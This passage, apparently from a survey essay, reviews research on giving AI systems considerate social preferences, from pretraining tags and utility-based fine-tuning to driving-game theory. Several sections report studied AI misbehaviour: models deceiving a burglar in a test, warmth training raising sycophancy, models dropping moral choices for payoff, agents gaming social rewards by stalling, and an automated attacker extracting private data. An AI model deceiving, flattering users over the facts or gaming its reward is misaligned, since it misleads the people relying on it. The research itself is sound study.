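- *Filtering* discards the documents with the worst scores, much as a designer might clone only the considerate drivers.
- *Reward-weighted regression* keeps everything but weights each segment exponentially by its score, as in the resampling that Koev rejected.
- *Conditional training* puts a "good" or "bad" tag before each segment. The model learns from all the text, and the user later asks for text that follows a "good" tag.

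Conditional training worked best overall. It cut the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the resulting model was slightly better than an ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. After further training on a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored close to the ordinary model. On programming, however, the model trained to write tidy code solved fewer problems than the ordinary one.

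Filtering also reduced bad text, but in two of the three experiments it moved the model's output furthest from that of GPT-3, a much larger model that Korbak and colleagues used as a reference for general ability. Reward-weighted regression barely improved the scores and still reduced ability. These results support Koev's decisions to keep every recording and to avoid exponential weights. They also suggest a baseline that Koev did not try: tagging each driving recording with its social score, then running the trained car with the "considerate" tag.

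Models leaked less personal information when the preference was introduced earlier in training. The leakage score was 0.0013 when the preference was present throughout, 0.0018 when it entered halfway through, and 0.0023 when it entered for roughly the last tenth. (The text gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last case, apparently a slip for 330 million.) An automated attacker using hostile prompts needed ten rounds to make the model trained with the preference throughout leak as much as the fine-tuned model did after one.

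Korbak and colleagues report that Google's PaLM 2 later got good results on toxicity by tagging only a fraction of its pretraining text. But avoiding insults is only a small part of being considerate, because a polite model can still choose the selfish option whenever it has something to gain.

### Choices from a utility function

Economic games test that kind of choice. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) builds on 2024 work by Tennant and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models towards cooperative moral behaviour. Lu and colleagues start from an explicit utility function, calculate the best choice in hundreds of games, and fine-tune GPT-4o on the worked solutions. The model therefore learns by imitating demonstrations derived from the utility function.

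Their training game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. One version of the model learns to maximise its own expected payoff. The other learns a "Kantian" utility:

U = ½ · (expected payoff against the other player) + ½ · (payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

This utility contains no term for the other player's welfare, so it cannot be placed on the scale of social angles. It favours cooperation because it takes into account what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 65, mutual defection gives each 25, and a lone defector gets 90 while the lone cooperator gets 10. The researchers assumed that 33 per cent of opponents open with cooperation, 28 per cent cooperate in response to cooperation, and 11 per cent cooperate even after a defection. Always defecting then earns an average of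 39.3 against these opponents but only 25 against a copy of itself, so U is about 32. Opening with cooperation and returning it earns 31.8 against the same opponents and 65 against a copy, so U is about 48.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated much more than people did: it opened with cooperation 97 per cent of the time and returned it 98 per cent of the time, compared with 30 and 31 per cent for people. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, two small reasoning models, hardly cooperated in the same dilemmas. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) also found that models often abandon moral behaviour in repeated games when it lowers their payoff, even when the instructions state the moral context explicitly.

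Fine-tuning on 400 examples for each version changed GPT-4o's behaviour a great deal. The self-interested version never returned cooperation, while the Kantian version returned it 89 per cent of the time. But the self-interested version always opened with cooperation, even though in the game above, given its stated beliefs about the opponent, cooperating was worth about 36 points and defecting about 56. Lu and colleagues suspect that their examples contained too many games in which opening with cooperation was the right choice.

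The self-interest did not carry over well to other games. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes a division of 100 points, and if the other rejects it, both get only 10. A self-interested player should accept an offer of 15 points. People accepted it 81 per cent of the time, but the self-interested model always rejected it. In a game about trust, the model returned money 55 per cent of the time when keeping it would have paid more.

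Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function to all the choices. The Kantian model's estimated weight on universal behaviour was 0.41, close to the intended 0.5. But its guilt weight was 0.44, although its training examples implied zero. The original GPT-4o had a guilt weight of 0.61, so fine-tuning seems to have added a new preference while leaving much of the old one in place.

The two versions still differed outside the games. In a simulated market with two sellers and instructions that emphasised competition, the self-interested model set the standard competitive price, the Kantian model priced below it, and the original GPT-4o priced above it.

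Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, stayed close to GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning also made the model less prone to social stereotypes, harder to trick into giving harmful answers, and less likely to refuse harmless requests. None of these tests covers mathematics or programming, so the evidence that the model kept its skills is encouraging but limited.

Reinforcement learning can also instill moral preferences. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded models for choices that fit a chosen ethical theory and tested them on dilemmas unlike those in training. The method worked for utilitarian and duty-based ethics, although the duty-based model still had an alignment score of 0.265 with utilitarian choices. Virtue ethics was harder to teach, perhaps because it is less clear which individual choices it favors.

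### Changing internal representations

A designer can also train the network's internal activity instead of its answers. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) draws on neuroscience theories that attribute empathy to overlap between how the brain represents oneself and others.

Their program runs the model on pairs of prompts. In one prompt's scenario, the model wants to steal an object and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the average squared difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts, at one chosen layer. Koev's added term also uses a squared penalty to pull one quantity towards another, but Koev's full loss includes an imitation term to protect the model's skill, which this loss lacks.

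In the test, the model and Bob both want an expensive object, and Bob asks the model where it is. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. MT-Bench is a general test of conversational ability with scores up to 10.

| Model | Deceptive before | Deceptive after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
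| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

Simply asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The reduction in deception also extended to new names and wording, but it generalized less in Mistral than in the two larger models. In a treasure hunt with the same kind of conflict, Mistral still deceived 99.7 per cent of the time, whereas the larger models stopped completely.

Carauleanu and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as small. But Mistral, the only model that lost nothing on MT-Bench, was also the model whose honesty transferred worst. The two models whose honesty transferred better each lost between 0.4 and 0.5 points, which is at least about twice the spread between training runs. Three models are too few to establish a trade-off, and any fine-tuning might have caused the same drop. Training a model to produce similar internal activity on pairs of prompts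 unrelated to self and other would be a useful control.

The method could also damage the ability to keep track of what someone else believes, which considerate behaviour requires. When the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, the two smaller models always reported correctly where Bob thought it was, but CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100 to 95.2 per cent.

It is also unclear whether the models became more concerned about Bob. A model could pass by learning to name whichever room it would choose for itself. In the main test, answering honestly helps a burglar, which a considerate person might not want to do.

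*Persona vectors*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, give designers another way to work on a model's internal activity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find one. Given a description of a trait such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), a program collects the model's internal activity on answers that show the trait and on answers that do not. The vector is the average activity for the first group minus the average for the second. Subtracting this vector while the model writes suppresses the trait.

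The vector can also prevent a trait from developing. Suppose a set of training examples would push the model's activity two units in the sycophantic direction. If the program adds those two units during fine-tuning, the network can fit the examples without changing its weights to produce that shift. When the program then removes the vector, the model should be less sycophantic than after ordinary fine-tuning. A designer who wanted a warm but truthful model could train it on warm answers while adding the sycophancy vector. This would work only if the network represents warmth and sycophancy separately enough to learn one without the other.

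### Warm models that make more mistakes

The strongest evidence that social dispositions may be hard to separate from competence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 answers in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten answers.

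The researchers measured warmth with a score that compares how probable a text is after a phrase such as "The friend said" with how probable it is after "The stranger said". All five models became warmer, and human raters agreed. The researchers then asked the models factual questions with checkable answers.

| Test | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
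| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of 4 to 35 per cent. (The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages.) These questions contained nothing personal, so the warm models got worse at a task that did not require warmth.

The gap widened when the questions contained something personal. If the user mentioned feeling sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. If the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap was 11 points. People sometimes agree with a sad person's mistake to avoid hurting them, so this part of the loss may come from the trained disposition itself, applied where it does harm.

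Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on the cause:

- **General ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The rise in errors therefore does not look like a general loss of knowledge or reasoning.
- **Refusals.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so weaker safeguards are an unlikely explanation.
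- **Length.** The warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877. Adjusting for this reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- **Cold training.** The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be blunt and unemotional. Depending on the model and condition, errors ranged from 3 points more than the original to 13 points fewer.
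- **Instructions.** Asking three of the models to be warm, without any fine-tuning, caused similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

The cold training is the most informative check because it keeps the topics and number of examples the same. It shows that this amount of fine-tuning on these conversations need not reduce accuracy. The match is imperfect for GPT-4o because its cold version was trained more gently, with a lower learning rate.

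The check doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose if its training answers had no added style. A blunt style might improve accuracy by itself, as it did for Llama-70b, which would make the warm style look worse by comparison. The check also doesn't separate the effect of the friendly tone from the effects of other changes GPT-4o may have made, such as softening a correction. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten answers with the originals.

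The claims about warmth training became more cautious between preprint and publication. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, ran the cold control on two models and said that this ruled out the training process and data as causes of the lower reliability. The published version adds GPT-4o to the control and acknowledges that warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth. Its title says that warmth training "can" reduce accuracy.

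### The disposition, the data or the amount of training?

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues published a direct reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They added the missing comparison by fine-tuning models on the original, unrewritten answers, using 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models of about 8 billion parameters each.

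Averaging their results on trivia, common misconceptions and medical knowledge, three of the subjects that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, gives these changes in accuracy:

| Model | Original answers | Warm answers | Warm answers, task-aligned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 |

Training on the original answers did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a *distribution shift*, since the training conversations are long and varied while the tests consist of single, precise questions. The DeepSeek model's accuracy in mathematics, for example, fell from 82 to 55 per cent after training on the original answers. The model may have picked up habits from weaker answers and lost some of its own habits.

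The two groups' results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained small models on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training in a cold style did little harm to larger models. A small amount of training may leave general ability mostly intact, so the effect of the warm style stands out. With ten times as much, the conversations themselves may do enough damage to hide that effect.

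Shi and colleagues' control also has a weakness, because it compares rewritten warm answers with the original answers. If the rewriting also corrected or clarified some answers, this would offset part of the harm from warmth. A neutral rewrite by the same model would be a better comparison.

The control also provides little evidence about sycophancy. In Shi and colleagues' test, the original Llama model resisted the user's opinion only 3.7 per cent of the time, and the other two resisted less than 7 per cent of the time. Warmth could hardly make these models more agreeable, so the test could not have detected an effect like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

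The last column of the table shows results for warm training on a different set of 4,803 examples, which Shi and colleagues chose to match the tasks in their tests. Accuracy barely fell, but many of the examples came from the training portions of the same benchmarks, so practice on similar questions may have offset a loss. The models also gained less warmth, which makes the result less impressive. On a test of counselling answers, the Llama model's empathy score rose from 3.47 to 4.28 after warm training on the conversations, but only to 3.61 after training on the matched examples. The Qwen model's score fell after training on the matched examples.

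Emotional questions did not reveal a large loss of accuracy in these models. Shi and colleagues added expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to questions from ten tests. On the same three subjects, the warm Llama and DeepSeek models were on average only 1.5 points less accurate than the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues found a much larger gap of almost 9 points with emotional questions, although the models, training data and wording all differed.

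Instructing a model to be warm is a cleaner test of the disposition than training it to be, because the network doesn't change and so can't have lost any abilities. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to be progressively warmer, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.5 to 84.6 per cent. An instruction to be warm in every answer reduced its trivia score from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent. Asking for warmth can therefore reduce accuracy without any training, although Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that warmth is not the root cause of lost reliability.

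Even here, the effect depends on the model. The same general instruction raised Llama's accuracy in mathematics from 39.0 to 64.6 per cent, probably because the longer prompt led it to work through the problem. The instruction also halved Llama's accuracy in medical reasoning, from 43.4 to 21.7 per cent.

GPT-4o-mini avoided most of the loss of accuracy when given a narrower prompt that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts. Its accuracy in mathematics stayed within 1.1 points of the original, and its trivia score was higher than with any other prompt. The harm therefore seems to come largely from showing warmth everywhere, including where the user only needs a correct answer.

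Teaching the model when to be warm was less successful. Shi and colleagues rewrote the 4,803 examples so that mathematical answers were direct, corrections were firm and emotional support was warm. This raised Llama's resistance to users' opinions from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent, but it still agreed in more than nine cases out of ten. Even with the tone matched to the task, its programming score fell by 11 points.

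*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to make models warm without making them compliant, by combining warm answers with a persona less inclined to go along with the user. In four models, this gave safer behaviour than ordinary warmth training, and all four were still warmer than before fine-tuning. They also lost a little accuracy on MMLU, so general competence fell slightly even though the training had its intended social effect.

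The paper suggests that a network represents warmth and compliance as similar directions, so moving the model towards one also moves it towards the other. Its measurements support this only in part. Ordinary warmth training reduced the overlap between the two directions in all four models, yet still made the models less safe. The new method reduced the overlap further in three of the four, but in the Qwen model it reduced it slightly less than ordinary training did.

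Rewarding empathy directly may have a similar drawback. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-7B more empathetic, and its factual recall and honesty declined. They trained only one model, once, and had no comparison to separate the effect of the empathy reward from the effect of further training.

To separate the three causes, researchers would have to fine-tune the same models on warm and neutral rewrites of the same answers, using several amounts of data, and then test each model on prompts with and without a user's false belief. They would also need more capable models, since the strongest ones in the fine-tuning experiments on warmth, GPT-4o and Llama-70b, date from 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that the smallest models lose general knowledge more easily than larger ones.

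## How can a social prior make outcomes worse?

A trained system can keep all of its skill, do exactly what its social term rewards, and still leave other people worse off. The cause is then either what the term measures or how others react to an agent that follows it.

### Scoring well by doing nothing

Koev's altruistic car rarely crosses, and its social term rewards it for waiting. Researchers who study *side effects*, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal, have a similar problem. They usually subtract a penalty β·d from the task reward, where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β is a weight. If an agent does nothing, d tends to be zero, so the agent avoids the penalty.

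But a crossing that disturbs nobody also scores zero, so the task reward favours crossing no matter how large β is. Under Koev's term, by contrast, waiting beats even a harmless crossing at a high enough social angle. A penalty causes withdrawal only when every useful action carries some risk. If a crossing is worth 7 points and has a 5 per cent chance of reducing a neighbour's score by 1 point, the car should still cross until β passes 140.

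The baseline needs care in traffic. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, list three that Krakovna and colleagues considered in 2019:

- **The initial state.** The car then pays for everything that changes after it arrives, including a queue behind somebody else's breakdown.
- **The state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing from the start.** This spares the car the blame for the breakdown, but standing still in a lane becomes harmless by definition, even with ten vehicles stuck behind.
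- **The state that would follow from doing nothing now.** For a moving car, "nothing" may mean rolling on at the same speed, and then braking for someone counts as the interference.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises actions that change the agent's own ability to pursue a set of other goals. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues object that this ignores everyone else's abilities. In their test world, agents share a single key to a factory. An agent that takes the key away loses no ability of its own, but the next agent cannot get in to work.

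Their own agent acts first, and when it finishes it receives w times the expected future reward of those who act after it. One version caps that future reward at its value before the agent acted. The agent then loses reward for leaving others worse off but gains none for leaving them better off. At a crossing, this would remove the reward for waiting.

The harm-only version also preserves a bad status quo. In one example, an agent can leave a doll anywhere, and several other agents will each want to fetch it later. The first agent leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it closer to most of the others would move it further from one of them.

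An agent can also avoid a bad social score by never finishing, because the score arrives only when it finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step carries a penalty and future rewards are not discounted, since the penalties for endless delay then add up without limit. With discounting, it can happen. For example, with a penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalties for endless delay total only 100, so never finishing gives a higher return than finishing whenever the social score would be below −100.

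More concern for others can also turn into waiting that helps nobody overall. When two agents share the test world and the single key, the first agent's weight w on the other's reward gives these results:

| w | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With even a tiny social-preference weight, the first agent returns the key, losing 1 point and saving the other agent 90. With a weight above 1, it also waits for the other agent to finish first, which transfers 8 points to that agent without raising the total. When the agents worked one after the other, a large weight led the first to haul extra materials for the second, who could have fetched them at least as easily.

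A simple safeguard is to keep w at or below 1, or the social angle at or below 45°. The agent then gives up a point only if others gain at least a point. This works only if the agent's score and the others' score use comparable units.

A car may also fail to make progress because its reward gives its own progress no weight. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), people merged alongside cars with different rewards and judged how considerate each car was. For most of the cars, the more selfish the car was, the less considerate it seemed. But people found the car that optimised only the human's reward the least considerate of all. After the human had changed lanes, it was free to merge but did not, and its movements looked random. Once such a car can no longer affect the human, its reward is the same whatever it does. Adding even a small weight on its own progress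 would make some actions better than others.

### Rewarding the gesture

Suppose two cars reach a crossing together, with these payoffs (the row car's first):

| | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

An outcome is stable if neither car gains by changing its choice alone. For two selfish cars, the stable outcomes are the two in which one car goes and the other yields.

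Two cars that value only each other's payoff have the same stable outcomes. If the other car is yielding, going raises that car's payoff from 0 to 1, because it can cross afterwards. If the other car is going, yielding raises its payoff from −10 to 3. An altruist who cares about results will not wait for a car that is also waiting, because that doesn't help the other car.

Now each car receives its own payoff plus a bonus b for yielding. Against a yielding car, going earns 3 and yielding earns b. If b is above 3, both cars wait forever, collecting their bonuses, and their combined payoff from the crossing itself falls from 4 to 0.

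Koev's yielding reward works like this bonus, because it does not depend on whether any neighbour gets across. We can estimate when a standoff would score higher than crossing by using the egoistic expert's average returns (7.13 own-task and −2.00 social) as the value of crossing. A car that stands still for all 20 decisions loses 3.5 own-task points and earns 4 social points for each vehicle beside it. Standing still then scores higher above a social angle of about 61° with one vehicle, 47° with two and 37° with three. A 45° car at a four-way junction with three other cars waiting would therefore score higher by not crossing.

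Koev's tests could not reveal this problem because the other vehicles were ordinary simulator drivers that received no reward for yielding. A standoff would not raise others' average reward, a measure Koev set aside because it barely separated the prosocial and altruistic experts.

The designer could give the bonus only when another vehicle goes through. In the two-car game, a car facing a yielding car then earns 3 by going and 0 by waiting, so the standoff is no longer stable, however large the bonus is.

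### Two considerate drivers and one gap

Even when the stable outcomes are good, the two cars have to settle on the same one. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, study a car that must change lanes to get past a stopped vehicle while another car drives alongside. Each driver maximises

(1 − u) · own reward + u · other driver's reward

where u runs from 0 for an egoist to 1 for a complete altruist. Many planning systems assume that one driver leads and the other responds. On the road nobody has agreed who leads, so the drivers may plan for different outcomes, which Geary and Gouk call a *conflict*. Two egoists both take the gap. Two complete altruists both leave it open, and neither gets what it wants.

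In the two-car game, a driver prefers to go first if u is below ½ and second if u is above ½. Two drivers with the same u therefore prefer the same role, unless u is exactly ½ and neither has a preference. A manufacturer that gives every car the same social angle creates this situation whenever two of its cars meet. The human players in Yang and colleagues' crossing game did best when their angles differed and summed to about 90°.

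Geary and Gouk measure the share of all pairs of settings that lead to conflict. With equal stakes, it is 100 per cent for drivers who ignore each other's rewards and 50 per cent for drivers who use the formula above or a social angle. Their own method, *augmented altruism*, lowers it to 39 per cent. Each driver takes account of the other's concern for it, which depends on its concern for the other, and so on. Solving this loop gives driver i the reward

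[(1 − uᵢ) · rᵢ + uᵢ(1 − uⱼ) · rⱼ] / (1 − uᵢuⱼ).

If both drivers have the same u below 1, this simplifies to (rᵢ + u·rⱼ)/(1 + u), and each driver's own reward counts for more. Two identical cars then both prefer to go first, however altruistic they are. With equal stakes, the inequalities also show that the two drivers can never both prefer to go second. Augmented altruism therefore prevents standoffs where both drivers wait for each other, but in every remaining conflict both want to go first, which is more dangerous.

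The measure doesn't separate the two kinds, and neither do the driving times in Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, because every failed run counts as 10 seconds, whether the cars stalled or collided. In the simulated lane changes, drivers who agreed finished in 6.25 seconds on average if the merging car went ahead and 4.87 if it went behind. The average was 10.0 seconds when both drivers yielded and 9.89 when both tried to go first.

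A right-of-way rule is a simpler remedy. If the car on the right always goes first, neither car in the two-car game gains by breaking the rule while the other follows it, at any social angle from 0° to 90°.

### When others adapt

Other drivers also learn from what a car does, and this can make concern for others pay off or backfire. The favourable case is the *stag hunt*. Two players each choose to hunt a stag or to forage, and hunting succeeds only if both do it. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define the game by

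h > c ≥ m > g

where h is each player's payoff when both hunt, m is the payoff when both forage, and g and c go to a lone hunter and the forager who stayed behind. A selfish player hunts only if the chance that the partner will hunt is at least

p* = (m − g) / [(m − g) + (h − c)].

With h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −2, a player who considers only their own payoff must be more than 75 per cent confident that the other will hunt before hunting is the better choice. If both players start with less confidence than that, they learn to forage, although hunting together would give each of them twice the payoff. For a player who weights both payoffs equally, the threshold is only 37.5 per cent.

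Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that when either player cares more about the partner, both learn to hunt from a wider range of starting beliefs. Above some level of u, one concerned player is enough for both to learn to hunt from any uncertain starting belief. Calculated from the payoffs, that level is (m − g)/(c − g). It is 1 in the example, so a player who weights both payoffs equally makes success more likely but cannot guarantee it. Peysakhovich and Lerer found the same in experiments with such players.

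Prosocial preferences help only if the partner learns. If the partner will forage whatever the agent does, Peysakhovich and Lerer advise playing selfishly. The benefit also weakens in larger groups. With five players, one prosocial player helped a lot at the centre of a star-shaped network but had little influence when everyone was connected to everyone else. In a game where the player who makes the least effort limits everyone's success, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

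A crossing does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the cars do best by choosing different actions. Route choice does not always meet them either. In a *congestion game*, each road gets slower as more drivers use it, and altruism can make a bad outcome stable. Suppose two commuters each have their own short street. Each can also take a long route, over a shared bridge and then along the other's street. Each street takes 7 minutes per car using it, and the bridge takes 4 minutes per car.

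| Routes | First driver | Second driver | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both long | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| First short, second long | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Both short | 7 | 7 | 14 |

If two selfish drivers start on the long route, one saves a minute by switching to the short streets, and the other then saves 11 by following. Both driving on the short streets is the only stable outcome. Drivers who minimise their total time stay on the long route if they start there, because the first switch would raise the total from 30 to 32 minutes. For them, the worst stable outcome takes more than twice as long as the best. A little altruism is enough to cause this, because a driver refuses to switch once the other's minutes count for more than a third as much as his or her own, at a social angle of about 18°.

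In the stag hunt, the first player to change loses by it, and concern for the partner makes that loss easier to accept. In the road example, the first driver to change gains and the other loses, so concern for the other driver blocks a change that would soon have helped both. An altruist would still switch if it foresaw the other driver's response, but not if it were a learner that treats other people's behaviour as fixed.

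### Exploitation

Koev warns that if most cars are prosocial, a selfish minority may push ahead every time while the others keep yielding. In the two-car game, this could cancel the benefit of courteous cars. Suppose drivers meet at random, cannot tell what the other driver will do, and gradually switch to whichever choice has the higher average payoff. If a share q of all cars yields, the average payoff is 13q − 10 for going and 1 − q for yielding. These are equal when 79 per cent of cars yield, and both cars then go in about one encounter in 22.

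If half of the traffic is replaced with cars that always yield, going becomes more advantageous, so the remaining human drivers go more often, until 43 per cent of them go and 79 per cent of all cars yield again. The collision rate and the average payoff are the same as before. Collisions fall only when the cars that always yield exceed 79 per cent of traffic, and if every car always yields, none gets across.

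If people can recognise the courteous cars, perhaps by their sensors, they go first whenever they meet one, which avoids both crashes and standoffs. The passengers of the courteous car get 1 each time and the other driver gets 3, so the arrangement is efficient but unfair.

For games where one player can exploit the other, Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend strategies that cooperate only as long as the partner does. These strategies suit colleagues or neighbours better than strangers at a junction, who may never meet again.

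A designer who does not know how people will respond can learn from recordings of how they treat each other. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, prove a guarantee for an AI that plays a simple game many times with a partner whose preferences are private. They make two assumptions about the human population:

- **Consistency.** Whoever the partner is, each person does nearly as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight.
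- **Compatibility.** Any two people usually reach an outcome nearly as good as a stable one that no other stable outcome improves on for both.

Neither assumption is enough alone. Consistent people may all have settled into a bad habit, and recordings of it would not teach the AI anything better. Compatible people may refuse to cooperate ever again after one wrong move, so the AI would have to imitate them perfectly to the end. The number of recordings needed for that grows exponentially with the length of the interaction.

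With both assumptions, the AI can imitate people just long enough to learn what its partner wants. It then commits to a strategy to which the partner's best reply gives the partner a good payoff. Because the partner is consistent, he or she will adapt to it. The error from imperfect imitation is at most

N^(2(t+1)) · M · t² · log K / K

where N is the number of actions, M the number of possible preferences, t the number of rounds of imitation and K the number of recorded interactions. The exponent contains only t, so a long relationship needs no more data than a short one. But even with two actions, two possible preferences and five rounds of imitation, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 36 million recordings. The bound covers the worst case, and the method may need far fewer in practice.

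The theorem limits only the partner's losses, so it does not address exploitation. Çelikok and colleagues expect that, in practical cooperation, outcomes that are good for the partner will also be good for the AI. A partner who drives selfishly and always goes first is a counterexample, because that partner has zero losses.

### People outside the social term

Koev's social term counts only vehicles, so a car that stops across a footpath to let other vehicles pass earns the full yielding reward no matter how many pedestrians it blocks. Koev notes that an altruistic car can help the cars around it while obstructing a pedestrian, and that an egoistic car may assert itself most readily against cyclists and wheelchair users.

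A strong prior that covers only courtesy to other vehicles could make a car treat pedestrians worse than plain imitation would. Human drivers often stop for pedestrians, and a car that imitates them can pick up the habit. A larger weight λ on the prior makes the recordings of those drivers count for less, so raising λ to increase courtesy to vehicles may reduce courtesy to everyone else.

Koev's remedy, a separate term for vulnerable road users, needs its own weight, and an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues shows how much the choice of weight matters. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 points each time someone walks through it. When the first agent gives the second agent no weight, it walks through the garden. At a weight of 1, it goes around. At a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a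 fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path.

The designer could instead maximise the welfare of whoever is worst off, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also consider. This makes it harder to sacrifice a pedestrian for the convenience of several drivers, but only if the pedestrian is on the list of people whose welfare counts. Like inequity aversion, it also requires measuring everyone's losses on a common scale.

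### Who should choose the angle?

The setting that makes a car considerate can also make it selfish or hostile. Koev's formula allows any angle from 0° to 360°, and at 270° the car earns reward only for making others worse off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their weights in the same way. Software could block angles outside a permitted range, but a company that controls the software could remove that limit.

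Passengers have a claim to choose because they are the ones delayed, and they know when a trip is urgent. But other road users share the risk when a passenger asks the car to push ahead.

Manufacturers and fleet operators know best how a setting affects driving and can correct it when it causes problems. Koev points out that they also have reasons to choose a bad setting. A delivery company gains from faster trips while surrounding traffic bears the added risk, and a manufacturer could sell an egoistic setting as a sport mode.

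A regulator can represent people outside the car and stop companies from competing through aggressive driving. Koev suggests a minimum level of prosociality for automated cars in dense city centres. However, cars registered elsewhere could enter the area and take advantage of those that comply, and one minimum may not suit every place because driving customs differ. The angle also depends on how each company scales its two rewards, so a limit on how often a car makes others brake would be easier to apply equally to every make.

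Koev regards the choice as political because it affects many people who have no part in making it. That favours a public decision about who counts and how much risk a car may impose on them. Within those limits, operators could adjust the setting to local roads, and passengers could adjust it within a smaller range for urgent trips. If operators had to declare their setting, a court or an insurer could hold them responsible for it after a crash.
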